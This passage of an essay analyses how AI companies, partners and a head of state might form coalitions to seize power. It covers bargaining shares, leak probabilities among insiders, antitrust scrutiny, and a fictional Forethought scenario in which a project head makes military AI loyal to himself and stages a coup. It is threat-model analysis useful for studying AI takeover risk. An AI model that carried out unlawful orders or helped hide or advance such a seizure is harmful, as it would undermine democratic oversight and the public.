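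Adding a second manufacturer that could do the same job weakens the first. The four partners can join in 24 orders, and each manufacturer completes the plan in only two of them, so the first manufacturer's bargaining power drops from 33% to 8%. The shares of the model developer and the partner with government ties rise to 42% each. A coalition leader therefore has a reason to recruit a substitute for every essential partner.

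However, every spare also adds people who could reveal a secret. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking it, 30 insiders at one company would keep the secret about 55% of the time, while 90 insiders across three companies would keep it only about 16% of the time. Large companies also have lawyers and auditors, and are subject to disclosure rules. For example, the public learned the terms of Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX because SpaceX had to describe them in its prospectus.

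Competition authorities pay attention when rivals work together. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into the investments that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made in OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that year the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic, though it dropped the request in March 2025. These officials were looking only for harm to competition, but their power to demand documents would make a hidden agreement between companies riskier.

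### A company allied with a head of state

An alliance between an AI company and a president would have fewer gaps than any purely private coalition. The president could contribute a budget, legal authority, access to government systems and an army, which would give the company the existing force it lacks. The company could contribute the best models, the computing power to run them and engineers able to adapt them. The president lacks people willing to carry out unlawful orders, and the models could carry them out instead.

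This is why the combination worries some analysts. Forethought argues that the risks from loyal AI and from exclusive access to powerful AI make each other worse. A head of state with better AI advisers than anyone else could ask them how to get loyal systems into the army and whether those systems would support a coup. In Kastner's scenario, too, a chief executive gets most of what he lacks from a friendly president.

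The alliance would not immediately remove the president's other veto holders, and it would make the company's engineers veto holders too, since they could resign or talk to journalists. The partners would have to stay allied until AI had replaced enough of these people, which could take years.

During that time each partner would have reason to fear the other. If the company ran the models in its own data centres, it could turn them off or change whose orders they followed. If the president obtained the models and enough engineers to maintain them, he would no longer need the company.

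Forethought illustrates the danger with a fictional scenario in which the president puts a man named Reeves in charge of a government project to develop superintelligence. Reeves secretly makes the resulting military systems loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves sends the army's robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Lawful alliances between politicians and business leaders can also break down quickly. Musk spent more than $250 million to help Donald Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election and then worked in Trump's administration. In June 2025 the two men quarrelled in public over a budget bill. Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts, and Musk said SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which the United States relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station.

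Neither carried out his threat. Musk withdrew his within hours, and officials who reviewed SpaceX's contracts reportedly found most of them too important to cancel. Mutual dependence limited the damage and allowed a reconciliation, and Musk backed Republicans again in 2026. If AI let either side replace what the other supplied, that restraint would disappear.
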